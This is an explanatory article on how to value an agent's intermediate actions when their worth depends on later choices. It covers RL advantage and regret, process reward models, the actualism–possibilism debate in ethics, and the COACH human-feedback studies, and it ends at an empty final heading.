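# Judging an agent's intermediate actions when their value depends on its later choices

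## Why a step has no value until the next steps are assumed

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that pursues a goal by taking one action after another. A chess player is an agent, and so is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs tests until a program works. People who build or supervise agents often want to score a single action before the task is over, or to score each action after the run ends. They use the scores to train the agent, to choose between candidate actions, or to find where a run went wrong.

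Most actions partway through a task achieve nothing by themselves, which makes them hard to score. Taking an engine apart is a sensible first step for a mechanic who will reassemble it, but a poor one for a mechanic who will abandon the job. The value of the same step therefore depends on the *continuation*, meaning everything the agent does from then until the task ends. Anyone who scores the step assumes some continuation, knowingly or not.

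Scorers mostly assume one of three continuations. In the *optimal continuation*, the agent makes the best available choice at every later step. The *agent's own continuation* is the distribution of continuations it would produce, mistakes included, if it carried on many times from the same point. The *realised continuation* is the one that happened in the recorded run. Which one a scorer assumes can reverse the ranking of two steps, even in a task with only two decisions.

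### Action value, advantage and regret

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, has the most exact vocabulary for this. A *state* is the situation the agent is in. For a coding agent, that is the current code, the test results so far and the record of what it has tried. An *action* takes the agent to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A *policy*, written π, is the rule the agent uses to pick its action in each state. In modern systems the rule is usually a trained neural network, which may assign probabilities to several actions. The process ends in a final result. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the expected final result is the probability of success.

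Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, set out the standard definitions for a task with a fixed number of steps. When all the reward arrives at the end, the definitions come to this:

Vπ(s) = the expected final result when the agent starts in state s and π picks every action

Qπ(s, a) = the expected final result when the agent starts in state s, takes action a, and π picks every action after that

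V is the *state value* and Q is the *action value*. The value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action:

Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Qπ(s, a)

In the definition of Q, the action a is given, and the policy π determines only the actions that follow. Without π, nothing would specify those actions, so the expected result would be undefined.

The *advantage* of an action is the difference it makes compared with the agent's average behaviour in that state:

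Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s)

*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) applies these formulas to agents built on language models, with Q as the chance of completing the task. The advantage is then positive if the action has raised that chance and negative if the action has lowered it. Researchers also call the advantage *progress*.

Replacing π with an optimal policy, one that does at least as well as any other from every state, gives the optimal values, written Q∗ and V∗. The best action in a state has an action value equal to V∗, and every other action falls short of it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, define the *regret* of one action as the size of that shortfall:

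regret(s, a) = V∗(s) − Q∗(s, a) = −A∗(s, a)

Regret is zero for a best action and positive for any other. The optimal advantage is therefore never above zero, while the advantage under a suboptimal agent's own policy can be positive or negative. A mediocre agent that acts better than usual makes progress by its own standard but may still incur regret.

Subtracting Q∗, which averages over chance events, keeps luck out of the measure. In a task with random events, a best action sometimes turns out badly and a poor one turns out well. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of buying a lottery ticket. A score based on the reward received would favour buying a winning ticket, whereas regret, as the paper defines it, removes the effect of the draw and measures only the quality of the decision.

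### Backward induction

The standard way to compute optimal values is backward induction, which starts at the end of the task:

1. Go to the last decision in each possible course of events, where every action leads straight to a result, and find the action with the best expected result.
2. Write that best result on the decision point, as though the decision had already happened.
3. Move back one decision. Each action there now leads to a point with a number on it, so its action value is the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Pick the best action and write its value on this decision point too.
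4. Repeat until the first decision has a value.

The procedure avoids comparing whole plans one by one, but it assumes that the agent's later choices will be the best available. The value in step 2 is the value of the best action. If the agent will sometimes choose a worse one, that value is too high, and every value computed from it may be too high as well.

The centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, is a well-known case where people don't make the later choices that the theory assumes. Two players take turns either to claim the larger share of a growing pot or to pass it across. By backward induction, the first player should claim at once, because the last player would claim, so the player before would claim, and so on back to the start. In experiments, relatively few people claim at once, and players earn more as a result. A referee who marked the opening pass as a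 blunder would have calculated correctly but wrongly assumed that the other player would claim on the next turn.

The same procedure works for agents that do not play perfectly, with one change. At each later decision, the calculation uses the average value of the actions, weighted by how often the agent would take each one, instead of the value of the best action. The result is Vπ instead of V∗, and any difference between the two comes from this change.

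The textbook cliff-walking exercise shows the difference in behaviour. An agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. It loses 1 point per move and 100 for stepping over the edge, which also sends it back to the start. While it learns, it moves at random a tenth of the time. Q-learning, which estimates the value of a move assuming the best possible moves follow, settles on the shortest path, along the edge. Sarsa, which assumes the agent's own later moves, including the random ones, settles on a longer path further from the drop. The agent that uses Q-learning collects less reward during training because random moves sometimes take it over the edge. The edge path is best for an agent that never moves at random, and both methods arrive at it if the random moves are gradually reduced to zero.

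### A bug and two ways to fix it

Suppose a coding agent has a bug to fix and can start by either restructuring the faulty part of the program or patching the one line that fails. If it restructures, it succeeds 95% of the time when it follows up carefully, checking every piece of code that relied on the old structure, and 10% of the time when it does not. If it patches, it succeeds 60% of the time either way. This agent follows up carefully 30% of the time.

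Backward induction starts with the follow-up decision. After restructuring, the better choice is a careful follow-up, which gives a value of 0.95. After patching, the choice of follow-up makes no difference, and the value is 0.60. These are the optimal action values at the first decision, so restructuring has no regret and patching has a regret of 0.35.

Under the agent's own continuation the patch is still worth 0.60. Restructuring is worth

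0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.285 + 0.07 = 0.355

and the order has reversed.

A single recorded run of each option does not reliably rank them, because each run scores only 1 for success or 0 for failure. If the agent behaves as usual, restructuring succeeds and the patch fails in about 14% of such pairs (0.355 × 0.40). The patch succeeds and restructuring fails in about 39%, and the remaining 47% are ties. With ten runs of each, the patch has more successes about 82% of the time, but restructuring still has more about 9% of the time.

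| Continuation | Restructure | Patch | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.95 | 0.60 | Restructure |
| The agent's own | 0.355 | 0.60 | Patch |
| Realised, one run of each | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | Either, or a tie |

A realised result also depends on the steps that came after the one being judged. When a restructuring fails, the cause is usually a careless follow-up, so a scorer who marks down the first step is usually blaming the wrong one. Successes also mislead, since about one in five successful restructuring runs (0.07 out of 0.355) succeeded despite a careless follow-up.

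How careful would the agent have to be for restructuring to deserve its optimal-continuation ranking? If p is the rate of careful follow-up, restructuring is worth 0.95p + 0.10(1 − p), and it draws level with the patch when

0.95p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.60, so 0.85p = 0.50 and p ≈ 0.59

The patch is the better first step for this agent below about 59%, and restructuring is better above that. If the agent improved from 30% to 80%, the value of restructuring would rise to 0.78, even though the code, the bug and the step itself had not changed. A label that rated restructuring as the worse step when the agent was at 30% would then be wrong.

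### What each kind of value justifies

Suppose the agent currently restructures half the time and patches half the time. Its chance of success is the average of 0.355 and 0.60, which is 0.4775. Under its own continuation, patching has an advantage of +0.1225 and restructuring has an advantage of −0.1225. If a trainer uses these figures and makes the agent always patch, its chance of success rises to 0.60. If the trainer uses the optimal-continuation figures and makes the agent always restructure, without changing how it follows up, its chance of success falls to 0.355, below the 0.4775 it had without any scores.

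The improvement from patching is an instance of a general result, the *policy improvement theorem*. Let π be the agent's current policy and π′ a new one. If in every state the action that π′ picks has an action value under π at least as high as the state's value under π,

Qπ(s, π′(s)) ≥ Vπ(s) for every s

then the new policy does at least as well as the old one from every state:

Vπ′(s) ≥ Vπ(s) for every s

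The proof swaps in the new policy one step at a time. By the condition, using π′ for a single step and π from then on cannot lower the expected result. The same reasoning applies from the state reached after that step, so using π′ for two steps cannot lower it either. Repeating this to the end of the task replaces π entirely. A trainer who has exact values under the agent's own continuation can therefore act on them without making the agent worse on average, even though the agent's later choices are imperfect and the values describe a policy it is about to abandon.

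A companion result, the *performance difference lemma*, measures the size of the change. Viano and colleagues trace it to Howard in 1960 and to Kakade and Langford in 2002. Writing J for a policy's expected final result over the whole task, it reads:

J(π′) − J(π) = the expected sum, over all steps of a run by π′, of the advantages Aπ(s, a)

The sum is of the old policy's advantages, taken at the states and actions that occur in runs of the new policy. If none of these advantages is negative, the sum isn't either.

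The lemma also shows why labels that assume an optimal continuation carry no such guarantee. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) applies it by comparing the learner with an optimal policy. The learner's total shortfall then equals the sum of its regrets over the states it visits, so reducing regret at one step can increase the total if it leads the agent to states where it incurs more. In the bug example, an agent that always patches has a regret of 0.35 at the first step and none at the second, where its choice makes no difference. Its chance of success is therefore 0.60, compared with the possible 0.95. Switching the first step to restructuring removes the regret there, but takes the agent to a state where, 70% of the time, it makes a choice that lowers its chance of success by 0.85. The expected regret in that state is 0.595, so total regret rises from 0.35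 to 0.595 and the chance of success falls to 0.355.

If training brings every regret to zero, the shortfall is zero and the agent is optimal. A defender of optimal-continuation labels can therefore fairly reply that the follow-up should be trained as well, provided training can change it. Under the agent's own continuation, too, careful follow-up has a value of 0.95 against 0.10, so a trainer who improved the policy in every state at once would fix the follow-up in the first round. In the second round, restructuring would be worth 0.95 and would overtake the patch. Both methods can reach the best plan, but they differ in how the agent performs during training and if training stops early. Optimal-continuation labels can make the agent worse until its later steps improve, while own-continuation labels can leave it patching permanently if it stops visiting the restructured code and never practises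 the careful follow-up.

The guarantee for own-continuation values requires exact values, which a few runs from each step do not provide. Its condition must also hold in every state that the new policy will reach. *Muesli* (2021), a paper on improving policies in reinforcement learning, separates the advantages summed over the states that the old policy visited from a term for the change in which states are visited. The first part can rise while the second lowers performance, for instance when the new policy more often reaches a state in which it has had no training. Advantages estimated for an older policy can also lower performance where a good policy has to choose randomly between actions.

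### Two meanings of "process reward model"

Much of the current work on scoring steps uses *process reward models* (PRMs). A reward model is trained to score a piece of work. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score a complete response, from PRMs, which score each step given the problem and the steps before it. Developers use the scores to select the best of several answers, to guide a search while an answer is being generated, and as rewards in training.

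The name covers two different things, however. Some PRMs judge whether a step is correct. Others predict whether the work will eventually succeed.

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) use "process reward model" to mean a model that judges correctness. Their model gives the probability that a step is right, given that step and everything before it. They note that other researchers use the same term for models that behave like value functions. The usual training data for their kind of model marks where the first error in each solution occurs but doesn't label the steps after it. A later step can follow logically from a false one, so, as they explain, it may no longer be clear what "correct" means after the first error.

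The difference comes from how the steps are labeled. For correctness, people often read the steps and mark them by hand. For eventual success, a model commonly finishes the work many times from a given step, and the label records how often it gets the right answer. That frequency estimates Qπ, where π is the policy of whichever model finished the work.

Liu and colleagues point out that a logically correct step, such as a true line of algebra, need not have a higher chance of leading to the correct answer. In the bug example, neither opening contains an error, so a judge of correctness could reasonably accept both, even though their chances of success under the agent's own continuation are 0.355 and 0.60. Conversely, a mistaken step may do almost no harm, as when the web agent described by Xi and colleagues clicks the wrong button and then returns with the back button.

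Judging whether a step is correct requires no assumption about later steps, because whether a line follows from the lines above it does not depend on the lines below. But someone who chooses the agent's next step because it is correct is assuming that the agent will make good use of it.

Some models give both scores. Liu and colleagues cite BiRM and DuaShepherd, which each output one score for a step's correctness and another for its chance of leading to a correct solution. For agents that browse, shop or play games, Xi and colleagues argue that single actions have no clear-cut correctness, and they train their model to predict success and progress instead. Such a predictor has to learn from some agent's continuations, so its scores reflect that agent's strengths and weaknesses.

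## Professor Procrastinate: judging by what an agent could do or would do

Moral philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether an agent's own weaknesses should count when someone judges its next step. In their standard example, a professor is invited to review a friend's new book. The friend thinks clearly but writes murkily, and the professor would bring out merits that others would overlook, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. The second best is that he declines, and the worst is that he accepts and writes nothing, because then the book gets no review. Should he accept if he knows that he would keep putting the work off and never do it?

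Jackson and Pargetter give the best-known treatment of Professor Procrastinate in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). Holly Smith, then publishing as Holly Goldman, had described the original case in 1978. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) tells the story with a graduate student's paper in place of the book.

The professor can write the review. As Baker puts it in *Knowing Yourself*, "he suffers from a vice, not a compulsion". He also knows everything relevant. Both sides therefore agree about what he can do and what he would do. They disagree only about which of the things he can do count as options when judging what he ought to do.

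### The two answers

Possibilists say that he ought to accept, and actualists say that he ought to decline. In the encyclopedia's definitions, slightly simplified:

According to possibilism, an agent ought to do an act if and only if the agent can do it and it is part of the best series of acts the agent can perform from then until the end of their life.

According to actualism, an agent ought to do an act if and only if they can do it and what would happen if they did it is better than what would happen if they did anything else at that time.

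In terms of backward induction, the possibilist evaluates the earlier decision as if the professor would later make the best choice available, while the actualist uses the choice the professor would actually make.

Dag Prawitz and Fred Westphal gave the earliest defences of possibilism around 1970, and Patricia Greenspan, Fred Feldman and Michael Zimmerman have defended it since. Its best argument is a logical one, that if someone ought to do both A and B, then surely they ought to do A. The professor ought to accept the invitation and write the review, so he ought to accept the invitation. An actualist must either deny that he ought to accept and write, or hold that he ought to do both together but ought not to accept.

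Goldman and Jordan Howard Sobel independently worked out the first versions of actualism in 1976. Their case rests on how people ordinarily reason about the consequences of an act, which include the person's own later behaviour. Baker points out that someone who often overeats should not keep junk food in the house, even if keeping it and resisting it would be better still, say because friends would visit more often. Christopher Woodard gives the example of a woman with a fear of flying. It would be best for her to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but if she bought the ticket, she would not board. It is hard to believe that this is irrelevant to whether she should buy it. If a foreseeable failure counts when only her money is at stake, Woodard sees no reason to ignore it in moral questions.

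Zimmerman replies that possibilists can treat the two kinds of case alike, because what matters in both is what the agent controls. She can board the plane, so she ought to buy the ticket. The reply is consistent, but she would waste her money if she followed this advice.

### When the best plan ends in the worst outcome

The main objection to possibilism is that an agent who follows it may bring about the worst result. The harm is small in the book review case, but Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, describe a case where it is much greater. Alice is invited to her former partner's wedding. The best thing she can do is attend and stay sober. But whatever she decides beforehand, if she attended she would drink, drive home drunk and kill three pedestrians. Possibilism still implies that she ought to attend, however many people she would kill.

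Possibilists answer by distinguishing two kinds of obligation. Alice has an unconditional obligation to attend and stay sober, and a conditional obligation to decline if she would drink. This distinction makes the view easier to accept, but people are safe only if Alice acts on the conditional obligation and declines, which is exactly what actualists say she should do.

A related objection is that a friend who knows the professor well ought to tell him to decline, which suggests that he ought to decline. Feldman denies that this follows, because giving advice is itself an act, and the adviser, too, ought to do the best she can, even if that means saying something false. He imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right. Feldman is correct that good advice need not be true, but the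 comparison is not exact. Telling the child to turn left gets him to turn right, as he should, whereas the professor who follows his friend's advice does something that possibilists consider wrong.

### Excused by one's own faults

Possibilists object that actualism frees Procrastinate from the duty to accept the invitation because he is unreliable, while a conscientious colleague with the same invitation would have to accept it. They argue that a bad character should not reduce what a person owes to others.

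Baker tests the complaint on Bob, a tennis player who has just lost a match. Bob ought to walk to the net and shake his opponent's hand, but he is so angry that if he got that close he would freely choose to throw a punch. Keeping away seems sensible, but it is also rude, and it is odd that Bob's temper should make rudeness acceptable. The excuse sounds worse when the stakes are higher. Sarah, in the control room of a power plant, can save everyone by holding down a lever, but there is a spider on it. Although she is able to hold on, she would choose to let go and run, and everyone would die. If she sounds the alarm and leaves at once, half the workers survive. Baker finds it unacceptable for Sarah to justify the deaths of half her colleagues by saying that she would otherwise have let them all die.

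Actualists reply that accepting the invitation is part of the professor's worst course of action as well as his best, and that he would follow the worst. They can add that the discomfort about Bob is about his character. He is right to stay away, and the temper that made this right deserves the blame. Baker answers with a second player, Bob\*, who is just as furious but controls himself and shakes hands. Bob's opponent has grounds to be annoyed, unlike Bob\*'s, so Bob seems to have done something wrong beyond being angry. This is a fair objection to putting all the blame on character, but an actualist can agree that Bob\* behaved better and still hold that Bob was right to keep his distance, because he would have thrown the punch.

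Possibilism can be too lenient as well. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson describe Apathetic Andy, who could spend tonight either playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, and could give money to charity tomorrow in either case. Playing and then giving would be as good as reading and then giving, but he would give only if he had done the reading. Possibilism permits him to play, since playing is part of one of the best plans open to him, while actualism requires him to read, since he would then give.

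Baker concludes that ordinary morality is inconsistent here. People believe that a foreseeable lapse gives them decisive moral reason to avoid the situation in which it would occur, and that acting on decisive moral reasons is justified. They also believe that a wrong act does not become right because the agent would otherwise freely do something worse. Actualists reject this last belief, while possibilists deny that the lapse is a decisive reason, so each side can show that the other rejects something most people accept.

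### Jackson and Pargetter's own answer

Jackson and Pargetter held an unusual form of actualism, on which the professor ought to decline and also ought to accept and write the review. The two verdicts compare different options. Declining leads to a better result than accepting would, but the best whole course of action is to accept and write.

He can't both decline the review and accept and write it, which looks like a fatal problem for authors who hold that "surely no ethical theory should make it impossible" to do everything one ought. They answer that he ought to decline only because he would not write the review if he accepted. If he did accept and write it, this would be false, and he would never have had an obligation to decline. He can therefore do everything he ought by accepting and writing the review.

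Their view requires Jackson and Pargetter to reject the principle that whoever ought to do A and B ought to do A. It also yields strange verdicts when it compares an act only with what the agent would otherwise do. Suppose a man could go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, and would kill someone if he did not gamble. Compared with not gambling, gambling is what he ought to do, even though he could go to work. The blog post *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) treats this as a dispute about words. Everyone agrees that gambling is better than killing and that going to work is better than either, so the only disagreement left is about which comparison settles the English question "ought he to gamble?"

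A companion post, *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose there is no settled fact about whether the professor would write the review, only an overwhelming likelihood that he would not. Even if he accepts and does write it, he was very unlikely to do so when he accepted. He therefore still had a reason to decline, and so he cannot meet both obligations after all. The post concludes that he ought to decline. Accepting and then writing the review would be good, but he has no obligation to perform the whole sequence, because nobody can decide on a sequence in the way they decide on an act.

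### What the professor can ensure today

In one version of the story, the professor could sincerely resolve today to write the review but would still put it off. In another, he would write it if he sincerely resolved to, and he would fail only because he would accept with no intention of writing it. Under simple actualism, both professors should decline. That verdict seems far too lenient for the second, whose only obstacle is a false promise he need not make.

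Securitism treats the two cases differently. On this view, an agent's options are the courses of action they can ensure through what they intend now, and they ought to take the best of these. The insincere professor ought to accept, because he could form an intention today that would lead to a finished review, but the professor whose resolutions fail ought to decline. Goldman moved to a view of this kind in 1978, and Douglas Portmore later developed it in detail. In *What Are Our Options?* he argues that an agent's options are whatever is "scrupulously securable" at the time, which means roughly whatever the agent could bring about by having certain intentions along with permissible attitudes. If a man could make sure of eating a healthy dinner only by talking himself into the irrational belief that his life depended on it, the healthy dinner would not be one of his options.

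Securitism still excuses the professor who can't rely on his own resolutions. It can also imply obligations that it is certain to reverse later, even if the agent does nothing wrong in between. In an example by Jacob Ross, Satanists are about to kidnap Sally and corrupt her. In five years she will be able to refrain from killing her child, but no decision she makes today would lead her to refrain. The most she can ensure today is that she uses the less painful of two methods. Securitism therefore implies today that she ought to kill the child by that method in five years, but when the day comes it will imply that she ought not to kill the child at all. Ross proposed a version meant to avoid this reversal, but Cohen and Timmerman argue that it has the same defect.

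Securitists defend their view by saying that people should treat their own future acts, when they cannot now control them, as they treat the acts of others. Sally should therefore plan today around what she will do in five years, taking it as a fact. Actualists and possibilists were originally divided over much the same question, whether planning this way is sensible or evades responsibility.

### Two senses of "ought"

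Cohen and Timmerman, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, defend *hybridism*, which assigns a separate "ought" to each side of the debate. The professor's moral obligation is the possibilist one, to accept and write the review. A practical "ought" guides his choice and picks out the best course he can control at present. If any resolution he made to write the review would fail, he practically ought to decline. Declining is still wrong, but it avoids a greater wrong later. On this view, his faults do not excuse him, and the "ought" that guides his choice does not lead him to the worst outcome.

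The result resembles the possibilist's pair of conditional and unconditional obligations, but for a hybridist the practical "ought" is not a moral obligation. The moral obligation therefore provides the standard for criticism and does not guide what the professor does next.

Michael McKinsey's 1979 theory has more than two levels of obligation. Suppose Ben can press one of three buttons, which would kill one, two and three people respectively, or press none and kill nobody. If he presses the third, he violates three obligations: to press nothing, failing that to press the first, and failing that to press the second. Pressing the second would violate only the first two. The theory therefore ranks wrong acts, which neither simple view does.

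### When the agent might do the right thing

Most of this literature assumes for convenience that there is a fact about what the professor would do. *Probabilism* (2023) replaces that fact with a probability. Its example is Stella, a doctor who can give a patient two injections. Both together cure him, but the first alone does harm. If she gives the first, there is a 10% chance that she will go on to give the second. The paper values a cure at +10. In one case the first injection alone would kill the patient, valued at −10,000, while giving neither has a value of 0. The expected value of starting is

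0.10 × 10 + 0.90 × (−10,000) = −8,999

and Stella ought not to start. In another case the illness will kill the patient tomorrow anyway, so giving neither injection is worth −9,999. Starting is still worth −8,999, which is now the better figure, and she ought to start.

She is equally likely to finish in both cases, but starting is worthwhile in the first only if that likelihood is at least 99.9%, while in the second a chance of about one in ten thousand is enough. Simple possibilism implies that she should start in both cases, and simple actualism, on the assumption that she would not finish, implies that she should start in neither.

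The calculation doesn't depend on the further claim in *Probabilism* that there can be no truth in advance about what a free agent would do. Someone who thinks that Stella's future is fixed but unknown can use the same percentages to express the evidence, and the result is then what she ought to do given that evidence. The calculation also doesn't answer the complaint about excuses. *Probabilism* answers it for cases in which Stella is unable to give the second injection. But if she has a 10% chance of giving it, she is able to, and her own likely failure still excuses her from starting.

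Possibilism judges a step by the optimal continuation. Actualism judges it by the agent's own continuation, assuming the agent would always continue in the same way, and probabilism extends this to a range of possible continuations. Securitism assumes the agent will make the best later choices where it can settle them now, and the choices it would make anyway everywhere else. Hybridism uses the optimal continuation to determine what the agent owes and the agent's own continuation to determine what it should do next. No view in the debate relies on the realised continuation alone, because the professor will either accept or decline, and we cannot learn from what happens afterwards how the other choice would have turned out.

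## The virtual dog: trainers who judge against current behaviour

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's habits should affect how people judge its next step. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues used a simulated dog to test whether habits do affect these judgements. They wanted people without programming skills to be able to train robots by rewarding and punishing them as they act. Any method for this must assume something about what the rewards and punishments mean.

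A learner that treats its trainer's scores as points to maximise may avoid finishing the task, because finishing ends the praise. Many researchers therefore treated feedback as a comment on the action. In TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, the learner predicts the score its trainer would give each action and takes the one with the highest prediction. It ignores future scores, on the assumption that the trainer has already allowed for the action's later consequences. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that such scores can represent Q∗, the value of taking an action and then acting optimally. If they do, an action's score should not depend on how the learner usually behaves.

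There was already some reason to doubt this, since trainers tend to give less feedback as a learner improves, though that might be because they were getting tired.

### One step, three histories

The participants, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, a good dog took the shortest route around them, and an alright dog took a longer route around them that began with a step to the left.

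After every move, the participant set a slider that ran from −50 to 50. Its labels included praise and treats on one side, scolding and a mild electric shock on the other, and "Do Nothing" at zero. Each dog made three walks. Its behaviour on the first two was bad, alright or good, depending on the condition, and on the third it was alright, whatever feedback the dog had received. The researchers compared the feedback across conditions for the first step of the third walk.

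| First two walks | Third walk | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Alright | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad and punish it otherwise. Responses in the first condition differed reliably from those in the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report the number of participants, but their means, spreads and test statistics are consistent with roughly 15 to 20 per condition. People in the first condition also disagreed with each other, since the median response was +24 but the mean was only +9.8, which means the lower half of responses must have averaged below zero.

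The three rows would match if feedback depended only on the action. MacGlashan and colleagues call feedback *policy-dependent* when it also depends on how the learner currently behaves. Such feedback causes errors in a method like TAMER, which treats weaker praise for a familiar success as evidence that the action has become worse.

They demonstrated the problem on a small wheeled robot. Using TAMER, they gave it a rapid burst of rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they put out both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it then moved forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so it pulled the predicted score for staying below the score for moving.

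### Feedback as advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that a trainer's feedback resembles the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour in that situation. Their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), uses this feedback in place of the advantage estimate that a standard reinforcement learning method would compute.

In the simplest version, the learner stores a preference θ for each action and converts these into probabilities:

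π(s, a) = e^θ(s, a) / Σ_b e^θ(s, b)

After the learner takes action a and receives feedback f, COACH changes the preferences by

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here α sets the size of the change, and the gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction that raises the probability of a fastest. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the fact that common actions receive feedback more often. For this kind of learner, the rule works out as follows:

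- The preference for the action taken changes by α · f · (1 − π(s, a)).
- The preference for every other action b changes by −α · f · π(s, b).

Suppose the dog chooses its whole route in one decision. The route through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 0.5 and the shortest safe route 1. The dog currently chooses them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, so its average result is 0.15. It takes the detour, and a trainer who gives the exact advantage gives it 0.5 − 0.15 = +0.35. With α = 0.05, the value MacGlashan and colleagues used in simulations, the changes are

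detour: 0.05 × 0.35 × 0.90 = +0.01575

green squares: −0.05 × 0.35 × 0.80 = −0.01400

shortest route: −0.05 × 0.35 × 0.10 = −0.00175

The probability of the detour rises from 10% to about 10.26%.

Later in training, the dog takes the shortest route 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. Its average is now 0.85, so the detour earns 0.5 − 0.85 = −0.35, and the same rule lowers the detour's probability from 10% to about 9.75%. MacGlashan and colleagues use the term *policy shaping* for this pattern, in which a trainer rewards a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punishes it once the learner can do better. If the dog always takes the shortest route, the advantage of doing so is zero, so the trainer can stop giving feedback without changing the dog's behaviour.

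In simulations on a small grid, COACH learned best when the feedback equalled the advantage, while 29% of TAMER runs failed to improve in 100 attempts at the task. When the feedback gave fixed marks for correct actions, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. Each method did best with the feedback it was designed for, so the simulations don't show which kind real trainers give. COACH also taught the wheeled robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, but the trainer was one of the paper's authors and chose strategies that suit the algorithm.

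*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks, which learned tasks in Minecraft from 10 to 15 minutes of feedback. Trainers could give only +1, 0 or −1, so their feedback indicated the direction of the advantage but not its size.

### When COACH converges

"Convergent" in COACH's name means that learning settles on a policy that no small change would improve. MacGlashan and colleagues argued that COACH converges if the feedback is, on average, Qπ(s, a) minus any amount that does not depend on the action. The advantage meets this condition because it subtracts Vπ(s), which is the same for every action.

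Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, asked what happens when trainers give other kinds of feedback. They considered three:

- Reward feedback scores only the immediate result of the action.
- Policy feedback is 1 if the action is the one the trainer would have chosen and 0 if it is not.
- Advantage feedback compares the action with the learner's current behaviour.

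Shah and colleagues found that with reward or policy feedback, the original COACH can settle on a poor policy because it ignores discounting. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward worth less for each step of delay. In their example, going left earns 4 points and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only when γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and goes left even when γ is 0.5, where left is worth 9 and right is worth 10. Shah and colleagues are less clear about advantage feedback. They accept the original argument that COACH should converge with it, but their abstract says COACH can behave sub-optimally under all three types of feedback.

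Their own version, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γ once for every step since the start of the run. They prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback, for a different reason in each case. With reward feedback, the trainer doesn't have to forecast anything, because the algorithm credits each action with the rewards that follow it in the run. Over many runs, these average out to the action's value given how the learner itself continues. With policy feedback, a learner gets the highest total feedback only by following the policy the trainer has in mind at every step. With advantage feedback, the advantages of later steps average zero as long as the learner follows its current policy, so only the current step's advantage remains.

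The proofs assume that the trainer follows one of these formulas consistently. The proofs show that an algorithm can learn from trainers who make different assumptions about later steps, but they cannot show which assumption a person makes.

### Comparing with the past is not forecasting

An advantage compares a forecast of what will follow the action, Qπ, with a standard, the learner's average result Vπ. The dog experiment kept the action the same and changed the dog's history, so it gives good evidence that trainers' standards change, but much weaker evidence about what they expect to happen after the action.

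In the bug example, the coding agent's current chance of success is 0.4775. Two hypothetical trainers both subtract this figure, but one assumes the agent will follow up perfectly and the other assumes it will follow up as it usually does.

| Assumed follow-up | Feedback for restructuring | Feedback for patching |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.95 − 0.4775 = +0.4725 | 0.60 − 0.4775 = +0.1225 |
| The agent's own | 0.355 − 0.4775 = −0.1225 | 0.60 − 0.4775 = +0.1225 |

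Both would become stricter if the agent's past results were better, so either could produce a sign change like the one in the dog experiment. They still differ on whether to reward restructuring. COACH's convergence argument allows any standard that is the same for every action, but it requires the forecast to assume the learner's current policy. The experiment therefore supports the advantage's standard, which COACH can do without, but doesn't test whether trainers' forecasts assume the current policy, which COACH requires.

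Even the correct forecast is unclear for the bad dog. The true advantage of its step left depends on what it would do next if it returned to its old habits, but it had gone straight ahead on its first two walks, so participants had not seen what it would do from the square on the left. If it would have turned back and crossed the green squares, the step wasted time and had a negative advantage. Participants who rewarded the step may have expected the dog to continue along the safe route, or may just have been pleased that it had not walked onto the green.

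The condition in which the dog was alright throughout is also a problem for the advantage account. Repeating usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, yet this condition received the most negative mean feedback of the three. Participants had been asked to teach the fastest safe route and probably judged the dog partly against that standard. They may also have been reacting to disobedience, because this dog had ignored two rounds of their feedback, whereas the bad dog appeared to have learned from its punishment. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that trainers can only estimate a learner's policy by watching it, and leave how they do so to later work.

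### Recent evidence on shifting standards

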